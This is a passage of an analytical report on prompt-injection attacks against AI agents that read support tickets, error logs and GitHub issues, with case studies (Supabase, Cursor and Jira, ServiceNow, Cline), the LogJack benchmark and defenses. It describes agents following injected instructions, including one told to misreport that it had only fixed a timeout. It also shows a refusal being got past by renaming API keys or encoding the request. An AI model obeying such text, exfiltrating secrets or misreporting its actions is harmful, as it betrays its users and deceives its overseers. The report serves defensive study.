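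Salesforce did block the route for stealing data in a case that appears in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Researchers at Noma Security submitted a prompt injection through a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent about the enquiry, the agent put customers' email addresses into an image's URL, and loading the image sent them to the researchers. Salesforce had meant to block images from unapproved sites, but its approved list included an expired domain, which the researchers registered. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

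### More access than the support desk

The harm a ticket can do depends on who reads it. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration by General Analysis, an AI security company, in which the reader was a developer rather than a support worker. The developer's application stored customers' support messages in a Supabase database. The developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, and Cursor fetched them through Supabase's MCP server. One message contained injected instructions for the agent to read private data and write it back into the ticket.

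Supabase databases can use row-level security, which limits the rows of a table each user can see. Pomerium, a vendor of access-control software, explains that the customer could only create tickets and messages, while the support worker could read and answer them but not open the sensitive tables. Cursor connected under a special role exempt from the row rules. The customer could therefore get data through the developer's agent that the support worker couldn't have disclosed even by mistake. A company can limit its support staff's access carefully and still have this problem if a developer with wider access uses an agent to read the tickets.

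Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) acknowledged the risk but disputed the claim that its server bypasses row-level security. The company argued that the rules remain in force, although the server may operate with higher privileges, as it did in this case. The two accounts agree on the facts. The database enforced its rules, but those rules exempted the role the agent was using.

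Supabase also said it knew of no customer who had lost data in this way. It had already tried wrapping query results in a warning not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers. Both reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company advised never connecting an agent to live customer data, but acknowledged that many people building software alone with AI have no separate development database.

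Supabase now recommends read-only mode by default in its instructions for the MCP server. Read-only mode would have prevented the agent from writing the stolen data into the ticket. It wouldn't stop the agent from reading the data, and an agent with another tool, such as one for web requests, could still send it out.

### A support email that reached a developer's files

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* extends the same idea from the database to the files on a developer's computer. An outsider emails a company's support address. Zendesk turns the email into a ticket, an integration copies the ticket into Jira, and a developer asks Cursor to handle it. Marina Simakov of Zenity, an AI security company, published the research on August 1, 2025, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025).

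The attack, which Zenity calls "0click", still requires the developer to point Cursor at the ticket and to have Cursor in auto-run mode, in which it acts without asking for approval. Zenity says auto-run is common because approving every tool call is exhausting.

In the first test, a Jira ticket asked Cursor for the API keys in the code repository. Cursor refused, replying that it should not search for or expose sensitive data. Zenity then replaced the term "API key" in the ticket with an everyday noun and described what the secret looked like. This time, Cursor found an access token in the repository and sent it out. Zenity suggests that an attacker could collect such a secret by having the agent include it in a request to the attacker's website or post it on the Jira ticket as a comment, which may be copied back to Zendesk.

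The renaming worked because the first refusal evidently depended on how the request was worded. A request for API keys closely resembles the requests that developers train models to reject. If the ticket gives the keys a harmless name and describes only their appearance, the request looks like an ordinary debugging task of finding an odd piece of text that is causing a fault. Sending the text to a website can also look like part of the repair if the ticket says the site will explain the error. The action is the same in both versions, so a rule that blocked requests to unknown websites would apply equally to both.

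In *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, Willison (2025) writes that the injected text also instructed Cursor to report that it had fixed a timeout and to mention nothing else. A developer who read only that summary would think the ticket was closed.

The second test used dummy AWS credentials stored outside the repository. Cursor rejected several attempts, then accepted one that Zenity had encoded and presented as part of a troubleshooting request. Cursor decoded the text, searched the computer's folders and found the credentials. The External-File Protection setting was on but didn't stop Cursor from reading external files. Cursor then prepared to send the credentials but stopped for approval because Zenity had turned auto-run off for safety, so the test doesn't show that they left the machine.

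In one of Zenity's tests, Cursor decoded encoded text and acted on it. Pandey and Bhujang's experiment didn't test this, because its text was only made to look encoded, and that text always failed. Zenity gives no success rate for either of its tests, and Willison says only that the attack works "at least some of the time".

Zenity reported the problem to Cursor on June 27, 2025. Three days later, Cursor replied that it was a known issue and recommended that users review each MCP server before installing it, connect only to servers with trusted content, and list sensitive files that Cursor should ignore. Willison doubts that users can follow the second recommendation, because outsiders have so many ways to get their text in. For example, a Jira server and most of its tickets are trustworthy, but a developer can't easily tell which tickets began as a stranger's email.

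In August 2025, Snyk extended its free scanning tool to detect this combination of a Jira connection and Cursor's built-in tools. Models have also improved since. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its three newest models in Claude Code's auto mode, where software checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic commissioned that evaluation, and it didn't cover Cursor. Willison welcomed the result but wanted independent confirmation. He doubted that any such check could catch a setup instruction that recommends a malicious package as an ordinary step.

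### When the harm is a change

Willison defined the trifecta for data theft. An attacker who wants to change something instead doesn't need the third condition, a way to send data out. The agent only has to read the attacker's text and have a tool that can make the change. Those two conditions were enough for the Cursor agent to rewrite a website's DNS records in Tenet's test.

Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a security company, showed the same problem in ServiceNow, a ticketing platform for large companies. He created a user who could write tickets but couldn't read other people's, and put injected text in one of that user's tickets. Then, as an administrator, he asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent could read tickets but couldn't edit them. By default, ServiceNow's agents can call on one another for help, and the injected text prompted the first agent to do so. A second agent,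 which could edit records, copied the contents of a confidential ticket into that user's ticket, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on.

Both agents worked with the administrator's privileges because the administrator had started the task. In other tests, Costello got an agent to make the malicious user an administrator. The attacker could then log in and read private data directly. A filter on the agent's outgoing messages would not have stopped this, because the agent itself sent no private data out of the system.

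Costello's attacker was not a complete outsider but a user with an account and few privileges. The attack works only if the agents' tools can run without supervision. ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. When the findings became public in November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) quoted him as saying that "it isn't a bug in the AI", because the configuration allowed it.

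Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover harmful changes. Its second condition includes access to sensitive systems as well as private data, and its third is the ability to "change state or communicate externally". The rule limits unsupervised agents to two of the three conditions in a session, to avoid the most serious consequences.

Willison, in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition because the trifecta had missed some attacks on agents with tools. But he soon objected to Meta's diagram, which marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe if the agent has no access to sensitive systems or data. He argued that this combination can still do harm, and repeated the objection as simonw (2025) in a discussion of the piece.

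How much this matters depends on which systems count as sensitive. DNS settings and a list of administrators surely do, so Meta's rule would require supervision in both cases. Changes that look trivial are harder to classify. Waizel and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who has taken over a business partner's email account and submits a feature request. When a product manager uses an agent to reply, the agent comments on every open Jira issue with a link to a fake internal page that installs malware. Few companies would treat permission to comment on issues as sensitive, yet coworkers are likely to trust a link posted there. Waizel and colleagues don't explain how opening the page would install the malware, which would normally take another flaw or some help from the user.

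### An issue title and the Cline package

All of these ticket attacks are demonstrations. The best candidate for a case with real victims involves Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On February 17, 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line program on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Anyone who installed it during the next eight hours also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

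The company StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). The headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), taken from another company's blog, treats each download as a separate machine. The number of people affected is probably lower, because one machine can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too.

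A GitHub issue is a ticket for a software project, and anyone with an account can open one on a public project. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), confirms that the company began using Claude to sort new issues on December 21, 2025, and let it run shell commands. The software inserted each issue's title directly into Claude's prompt rather than passing it as tool output. An attacker could write a title that made Claude run code.

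The sorting job had few permissions, but it shared a file cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could plant altered files in the cache. The nightly job would then load them and expose its publishing tokens.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on January 1 (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). He followed up three times without a useful reply and published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials, and he passed the warning on. Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens, but six days later someone used the npm token it had missed.

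The evidence that an issue title led to the theft of that token comes mainly from Michael Bargury. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from January 28, whose title told Claude to install a package. He thinks its author copied the idea from Khan's test copy of the project, which had been public. The links in the chain are not equally well supported:

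| Link in the chain | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title could make Claude run code | Rizwan's account; Khan's successful tests in a copy of the project | Confirmed |
| Someone tried this on the real project | The issue that Bargury recovered | Strong |
| Claude ran the command in that title | No published log from Cline's project | Inferred |
| The nightly job loaded altered files | Unusual failures that Khan found from January 31 to February 3 | Probable |
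| Someone obtained and used the npm token | Rizwan's account of the February 17 release | Confirmed, but not how they obtained it |

Bargury has "HIGH confidence" that the person behind the issue stole the token and published the package. Khan calls the sorting job "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the attacker started there. Rizwan says only that an attacker "could" have used this route. The timing and the matching technique make the issue title the most likely starting point, but none of the three accounts shows Claude running the attacker's command or the token leaving Cline's systems.

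Even if the title did start the attack, the unauthorised release also required a human mistake. Cline deleted the wrong token on February 9, so the one used for the release still worked on February 17.

Cline describes the harm as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the rest of the package was unchanged. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a security researcher proving a point, but he objects to the low severity rating. Both views are reasonable, since users suffered little as far as anyone has reported, but the attacker could have used the same token to send them malware.

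The Cline case also shows the limits of checking one agent at a time. Claude couldn't read the publishing tokens, so someone reviewing only the sorting job would have found little private data to steal, apart from an Anthropic API key. The job was dangerous because Claude could change files that a more privileged job would later rely on. Cline has since stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access.

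## How often agents comply, and what the success rates mean

Zenity and Waizel et al. both showed that an agent could follow instructions in a stranger's ticket, but neither reported how often this happened. *LogJack*, a benchmark by independent researcher Harsh Shah, provides rates for operations agents that read cloud records. Shah tested eight models on April 9 and 10, 2026. With the benchmark's main prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the attacker's exact command as its first dangerous action, while Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, did so in 86.2% of trials.

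### How LogJack works

Shah wrote 42 pieces of text, including server logs, error reports, automated build output and CloudTrail events, and stored them among realistic records in Amazon's cloud. Ten are harmless controls. The other 32 contain an attack that tries to raise someone's permissions, steal data, change settings, create cloud resources or run the attacker's code.

Some attacks contain an explicit claim to override the system's instructions. Others look like ordinary operations advice and cite a nonexistent runbook by number. Others hide the command by splitting it across lines or placing it inside structured data.

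The agent has three tools for reading records and two for running commands. The test software intercepts every command and ends the trial at the first one it classes as dangerous. Each model attempted every text five times under each of three standing prompts:

- **Active:** the agent is a debugging assistant that can run commands to investigate and fix problems.
- **Passive:** the same, but the agent must only investigate and report, without carrying out any fixes.
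- **Encouraged:** the agent must use its tools, and should carry out a fix as soon as it identifies one.

This gives 160 attack trials and 50 harmless ones for each model under each prompt.

### Hijack rate and influence rate

The hijack rate is the share of attack trials in which the first dangerous command matches the injected one exactly. The influence rate is the share with any dangerous command, including one the model wrote itself. The table shows both rates under the active prompt, along with how often the model noticed the attack and how often it ran a dangerous command when the record was harmless. The last column shows the hijack rate under the passive prompt.

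| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Noticed attack | Dangerous command on harmless record | Hijack rate, passive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
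| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% | 0% |

The harmless records show how often this behaviour occurs without an attacker. Some describe resolved incidents and list the repairs engineers already made, to test whether a model will repeat those repairs. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of the harmless trials, so it would be a poor choice for this job even if no outsider could write to the logs.

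In the control trials, which used harmless records, Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often (18%) as it did on poisoned records (15.6%). But in 14 of the 25 poisoned trials where it ran a dangerous command, the command was the attacker's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a hijack rate of 0%, but the injected text probably still prompted it to run dangerous investigation and repair commands of its own. It ran such commands in 31 of the 160 attack trials and in none of the 50 control trials.

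The hijack rate may also be too low. Shah ends each trial at the first dangerous command because the test software's artificial reply would affect whatever came next. This is reasonable, but it means that an agent that first runs a risky command of its own can't go on to run the attacker's. In Sonnet's 31 trials, the next command is unknown. A command also doesn't count as a hijack if its wording differs slightly from the attacker's. On the other hand, the software recognises dangerous commands by fixed text patterns, which Shah calls brittle and hasn't validated.

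Six of the 32 attacks tried to make the agent run the attacker's code. Under the active prompt, Llama and Gemini each ran it in 29 of 30 trials, and GPT-4o ran it in 22. Neither Claude model ran it under any prompt. Encouraging the agent to carry out fixes raised GPT-4o's count to 28 but lowered Llama's to 19, a drop that Shah doesn't explain.

### Noticing an attack and resisting it

Shah concludes that noticing an attack and resisting it are separate abilities, because the two Claude models noticed most attacks and still ran dangerous commands. The totals don't quite prove this. Sonnet failed to notice the attack in 45 trials and ran dangerous commands in 31, so all 31 could have been among the 45. The same is possible for Opus.

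In one trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the injected text suspicious and removed a web address that would have received stolen data, but it ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a production system. A log of that trial would show that the model had detected the attack, but the attacker would still have changed the setting.

A model can also avoid a dangerous command without mentioning the attack. Qwen3 Coder Next did so in at least 80 of its 160 trials. It may have looked for a different fix, and slightly better-written injected text might have worked.

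The style of the injected text strongly affected whether agents complied. GPT-4o resisted one obvious attack in all five trials but ran the command from a disguised one in all five. Devstral ran a command that granted extra permissions and justified it by saying that the logs documented the resolution. Pandey and Bhujang similarly found that false claims of authority worked much better than direct overrides.

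### Why one instruction helped when another reportedly failed

Under the passive prompt, seven of the eight models had hijack rates below 2%. This seems to conflict with Tenet's account of Agentjacking, in which agents ran the planted code even when told to ignore untrusted data, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Tenet's warning left the agent to judge which data was untrusted, while "Do not carry out fixes" applies to every fix, whoever suggested it, so the model only has to recognise that it is about to change something. Neither researcher tried the other's instruction. Tenet's coverage doesn't give success rates with and without its warning, so the warning may have helped somewhat without stopping the attack.

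The drawback of the passive prompt is that the agent no longer repairs anything. *LogJack* scores only the commands an agent runs, not its report. An agent that obeyed the passive prompt could still recommend the attacker's command to an engineer, as the agents in AIOpsDoom recommended a MySQL downgrade.

Llama's 30% under the passive prompt is more worrying than it looks, because the injected text made Llama disobey an instruction it could otherwise follow. On harmless records, that prompt cut its dangerous commands from 22 in 50 trials to none. Under the active prompt, by contrast, some of its 86.2% may reflect a general tendency to run any command in a log.

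### Classifiers that missed attacks in log format

Shah also ran injection classifiers on the text that the agent's tools returned. The classifiers recorded their results without blocking anything, so they couldn't affect the agent's behaviour.

| Classifier | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 1 of 32 |
| Google Cloud's Model Armor | 0 of 32 |
| ProtectAI's open-source classifier | 1 of 32 |
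| Amazon's Bedrock guardrail | Does not inspect tool output |

Azure Prompt Shield caught only one attack, which openly claimed to override the system. ProtectAI's classifier caught one attack and flagged one of the ten harmless records, so an engineer could have inferred very little from its alerts.

Shah reports that the classifiers caught the same attacks when he presented them without the log format, though he doesn't give the detection counts for those texts. This supports the suggestion by Pasquini and colleagues that the log format is part of the problem, because the injected words stayed the same. But removing the log also shortens the text, and a short suspicious passage might be easier to detect whatever its format.

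A company testing a classifier should use complete records from its own systems, because an excellent score on isolated attack sentences may provide almost no evidence of how the classifier handles a stack trace.

Shah reported the Model Armor bypass to Google, which replied that its bug bounty programme did not cover guardrail bypasses. He also reported the Azure result to Microsoft.

### How Sonnet 4.6 scored both 0% and 90%

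Tenet reported that its Cloudflare attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. The same model had a hijack rate of 0% in LogJack. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap between nine successes in ten and none in 160, but the two tests measured different things, so both figures could be right.

First, Shah and Tenet used different injected text. Shah ran the same 32 texts against every model, while Tenet's 90% is for a single attack. LogJack's results for GPT-4o show that a model can follow one text every time and another never, so an average over 32 texts can't rule out a single text that nearly always works.

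The agents also had different tools and ran in different software. Shah's agent had general access to Amazon's cloud and a command line, with a prompt of a few sentences. Tenet used Claude Code connected to Cloudflare, in a setup that Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes as Cloudflare's own recommendation. The software around a model, often called a harness, supplies its own instructions and permission checks. Huang and colleagues compared such applications and rated the risk of tool poisoning low to medium for Claude Code but high for Cline. These ratings are qualitative and cover a different kind of attack, but they are a reason not to attribute a result to the model alone.

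Finally, the tests used different definitions of success. In LogJack, a hijack requires the attacker's exact command. In the Cloudflare attack, as SC Media describes it, the injected text reported a fault and the agent made DNS changes to resolve it. If the agent wrote its own command for those changes, the attack would not count as a hijack in LogJack. The changes might not count as dangerous either, because the categories Shah lists don't mention DNS. Sonnet's 19.4% influence rate is closer to Tenet's measure, but not equivalent to it.

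The 90% for AIOpsDoom counts recommended repairs, so its match with Tenet's figure is a coincidence.

Testing Tenet's text in LogJack's harness and LogJack's texts in Claude Code would show how much each difference matters, but nobody has published that experiment. Tenet's result is more relevant to a company that connects Claude Code to Cloudflare, even though it comes from far fewer trials.

### What a low rate means over many attempts

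An outsider can fill a log with poisoned records at almost no cost and may need only one to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Opus 4.6, with a hijack rate of 8.8%, 20 poisoned records would give 1 − 0.912²⁰, or about 84%.

Sonnet 4.6's 0% rate doesn't mean the risk is zero, because a rare event may not occur in 160 trials. Shah's 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, extends up to 2.3%. At that rate, 20 records would give the attacker about a 37% chance (1 − 0.977²⁰) of at least one success. That figure is the highest the interval allows, not an estimate of how Sonnet would behave.

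The upper bound of 2.3% may be too low, because the calculation treats the 160 trials as independent when they are 32 texts repeated five times each. If a model always reacted to the same text in the same way, the repeats would add no information, and the upper bound from 32 observations would be about 11%. The appropriate upper bound for Sonnet is probably between these two figures.

The poisoned records aren't independent attempts either. Suppose three of the 32 texts always work on a certain model and the other 29 never do, for an average success rate of about 9%. An attacker who sends 20 copies of one randomly chosen text still has a 9% chance of at least one hijack, because the copies all succeed or all fail. Sending 20 different texts from the set raises the chance to 96%. Opus's 14 hijacks could have come from as few as three texts, so this example may be realistic.

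Success also depends on how the agent reads the records. Sentry groups similar failures, so 20 forged events may reach the model as one issue. If the model reads several poisoned records together, detecting one could make it less likely to trust the rest. It could also treat matching advice across the records as evidence that the advice is right.

The formula can greatly overestimate the success rate over many attempts, as it does for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The estimate is close for ten attempts but much too high for 100, probably because some of the test's tasks were far harder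 to attack than others. Once attacks have succeeded on the easier tasks, further attempts are mostly against the harder ones.

These results came from adaptive attack campaigns, according to VentureBeat, so even an attacker who could learn from failures didn't reach 99%. But a company can't count on the same levelling-off, because it may be running one of the easy tasks.

### Results for newer models

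The models Shah tested in LogJack are now old, and some were already old at the time. Newer models do much better on general tests of indirect prompt injection. Most of these tests come from or involve Gray Swan, an AI security company. They cover coding, other tools and graphical interfaces rather than poisoned logs in particular.

Gray Swan developed one benchmark with Anthropic and government institutes in Britain and the United States. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that it contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results from Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 5. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

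Late in 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that it says it funds and controls itself. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models were close behind, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. The range is as wide as in LogJack, so a company can't assume that a recent model is resistant.

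Attackers who can change their text in response to the model are a harder test than a fixed set of attacks. The table separates the two where the sources allow it.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Could the attacks adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% in one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | No, a fixed collection |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% in one attempt, 5.5% within 15 | No, a fixed collection |
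| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% per attempt, 2.09% with added safeguards | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 0.41% | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 2.3% within 15 attacks | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test | 2.87% | Not reported |

The coding result for Opus 4.8 comes from VentureBeat, and the one for Fable 5 comes from Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's report on Fable 5. Fable 5's 0.41% probably includes the added safeguards, since the agency compares it with Opus 4.8's 2.09%.

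Without those safeguards, Opus 4.8 failed 14 times as often per attempt against the adaptive attacker as on the fixed benchmark. The scenarios also differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Still, the adaptive figures are more relevant to a company that expects a determined attacker.

GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% is 100% minus its robustness score of 97.13% for indirect injection, which OpenAI published on October 7. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) contrasts that score with 99.99% for direct injection. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes a similar gap for OpenAI's previous generation. The direct score is nearly irrelevant to an agent that reads error reports, because the attacker isn't the user.

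A good score in one setting doesn't carry over to another. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, yet 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it worked through a graphical interface. In LogJack, where it read logs and ran commands, its hijack rate was 8.8%.

Fixed tests also become less informative as developers improve their models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models score too well on common robustness tests for the results to reveal much, so OpenAI trained a model to invent attacks. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou) reports that 15% to 50% of attacks in earlier competitions also worked on other models,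 so an attacker may not need to know which model a company uses.

A model may also behave better in a test than in real use if it recognises the test. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi calls the model's resistance to injection "world class", but notes that it is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier Gemini models and that the effect on the results is unclear. LogJack could have a similar problem because all its commands use example.com, a domain reserved for examples, which might lead a model to think the danger isn't real.

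A targeted attack can quickly succeed against a system that had a perfect test score. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks in 720 attempts on Claude Code's auto mode, but *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. Anthropic's 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, so, as in LogJack, there were far fewer distinct attacks than the total suggests.

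The security vendor PromptArmor claims that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of business tasks, produced successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It also claims that no other known benchmark has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, although Gray Swan's tracker shows a 2.5% attack success rate for that model.

Even a low success rate matters when an attacker has many targets. If attackers succeed against 2% of companies within 15 attempts, someone who attacks 1,000 companies can expect to get into about 20, whether or not the attempts are independent. The rate for error trackers could be higher or lower than in Gray Swan's scenarios. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers are increasingly using long passages that resemble code and that models mistake for genuine instructions. Error events already contain stack traces, so such a passage would hardly look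 out of place in one.

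## Where the attack can be stopped, and by whom

Five parties affect what happens to a forged error event before it can do harm. The error tracker's vendor accepts and stores it. The author of the MCP server decides how much of it an agent receives, and the developer of the model trains the model that reads it. The agent's maker builds the software that carries out tool calls, and the organisation using the agent chooses its connections and permissions. One company can have several of these roles, as Sentry does with its tracker, its MCP server and Seer.

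After the Agentjacking disclosure, Sentry left the remedy to the model vendors, according to Propelex's blog post *Every step was authorized*. Tenet Security called the flaw "a limitation of the models themselves", but argued that the only place left to catch the attack was the agent's runtime, the software that surrounds the model as it works.

Each party can do something, and each lacks information that another has.

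| Point on the route | Who controls it | What they can do | What they usually can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Monitoring or ticketing vendor | Limit what arrives, record how it arrived, replace abused keys | Whether a real program or a stranger sent an event |
| Return to the agent | Author of the MCP server | Separate submitted text from the vendor's advice, leave fields out | Which other tools the agent has |
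| Reading | Model developer | Train the model to distrust tool output | Which fields of a record outsiders can write |
| Tool call | Maker of the agent | Ask for approval, check commands, confine them | Which actions are normal at this company |
| Permissions | Organisation using the agent | Remove tools, narrow credentials, close network routes | How the model will react to a new piece of text |

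The organisation's choices matter most when harm requires a combination of tools, as in Tenet's Cloudflare attack. Each of the two connections was reasonable by itself, and only the customer could decide whether one agent should have both.

### Whether vendors can fix the flaw

Tenet told SC Media that all three vendors said they couldn't fix the flaw at their end. That claim assumes that error reports need free text and that hostile text can look like ordinary repair advice. If both assumptions are true, no filter can remove all the hostile text and keep all the useful text.

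Both premises are sound, but the conclusion applies only to filtering. Sentry may not be able to tell whether a sentence is hostile, but it can identify that the sentence came from an event that anyone with the DSN could have sent. It can label the sentence with that origin, keep it separate from Sentry's own advice, or withhold it from agents.

A label showing where text came from works only if an attacker can't forge it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which planting one line about a text's source made a simple check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Software prevented this by tying each result to the tool call that produced it and ignoring any claims about the source within the result. For an error event, the MCP server therefore has to attach the label outside the submitted text.

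Labels can also disappear when a model rewrites the text. The same paper describes tests of memory systems that merge an agent's notes. In 48 of 49 combinations of system and model, merging kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. Storing an authority label with each note eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

Seer creates a similar problem for Sentry. SecurityWeek reports that in Tenet's test, Seer adopted the fake fix as its own. A cautious rule would give a summary the lowest trust level of anything that went into it, but because Seer analyses events, nearly all its diagnoses would be untrusted. Sentry could instead label each claim separately, so that a statement about the company's source code would keep its higher trust level, while a recommended package that appeared only in an event would be marked untrusted.

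A label that only the model reads can encourage caution but can't enforce it. Similar tags did little against forged structure in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment. Labels are more useful when software uses them to enforce a rule, such as refusing any command that contains text from a field that outsiders can fill in.

Sentry could more easily separate its own advice from submitted text by returning that advice through a tool whose output never includes text from events. An agent might still follow advice in a forged event.

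Withholding a field's text stops any attack carried in that field. Redpanda's Sentry server omits user and request details but returns event tags word for word, and Redpanda warns in its documentation that these tags can contain values supplied by users. A stricter server could return only the error type, file and line by default and require a separate permission for the message. The developer in the shop example would then lose the customer's phrase, much as with AIOpsShield's placeholders.

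Vendors therefore can't fix the whole flaw, but they can do much more than block one known string.

### Limits on the agent's actions

The other approach is to assume that the injected text will work and limit what happens next. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) applies this approach to agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. He assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent and asks what the surrounding software would still prevent. He reports no measurements of how well his design works or how much it slows an agent down.

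The table covers five such limits and whether each would have stopped the published attacks. These verdicts are inferences from how each attack worked, since the researchers didn't repeat the attacks with the limits in place.

| Limit | An attack it would have stopped | An attack it would not have stopped | Useful work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools | The DNS change in Tenet's Cloudflare attack | AIOpsDoom's harmful recommendation, if an engineer carries it out | Repairs by the agent itself |
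| Separate, narrow credentials | The Supabase theft, in which the agent's role was exempt from the row rules | Zenity's theft of a token from the repository the agent was working on | Comparing one customer's problem with another's |
| Approval before changes | Cato's Jira theft, if the engineer had read the reply before it was posted | A disguised repair that looks sensible to the approver | Unattended repairs at night |
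| Checks on commands | Agentjacking, if a rule had blocked unapproved packages | The DNS change, which used a Cloudflare tool, not a command line | Trying a new package or diagnostic program |
| Restricted network access | The package download in Tenet's Datadog attack | Cato's theft, in which the data left through Jira | Looking up outside documentation |

**Read-only tools** are the simplest limit. Shah writes in *LogJack* that an agent that can only read logs and describe resources can't run an attacker's code or raise anyone's permissions. It may still be able to read secrets, so the company also has to check how information could leak. For repairs, Podala Narasimha suggests a compromise in which the agent submits a pull request instead of changing the system directly. The team can then review the change and easily reverse it, but the repair has to wait for a reviewer.

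**Separate credentials** help investigators work out who did what. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney) describes Datadog's experience with its own agents. If an agent uses an engineer's token, the records may show that the token accessed customer data but not whether the engineer or the agent made the request. Giving the agent its own identity makes the incident easier to investigate but doesn't prevent it.

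Podala Narasimha proposes limiting access by allowing an action only if both the user and the agent have permission for it. This stops a junior employee from using a powerful agent to exceed their own access. It wouldn't have stopped Cato's attack on Jira, because the engineer was entitled to see the internal records. To stop that attack, the agent would need a credential limited to the task, such as one that opens only the records of the customer who sent the ticket.

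**Approval before changes** may have been the only thing that stopped Agentjacking in some of Tenet's tests. Propelex, reporting second-hand, says the attack failed only when an agent happened to ask for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. If that's correct, the outcome depended largely on the agents' default settings.

Shah recommends three levels of control instead of requiring approval at every step. The agent could read freely and would need approval to make changes, but software would block it from running shell commands or changing permissions. He expects this to stop most of the attacks in LogJack but didn't test it. These controls suit an operations agent better than a coding agent, which needs shell commands to run tests.

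**Checks on commands** can be fixed rules or another model's judgement. Podala Narasimha gives an example of a rule that stops an agent from deleting a running application or reducing it to zero copies. Kubernetes enforces the rule, so it still applies if someone steals the agent's credential and bypasses the agent's software. The rule applies whatever the agent's reason for acting, but somebody has to foresee each harmful action. A rule against deletion, for example, wouldn't stop a downgrade to MySQL 5.5.

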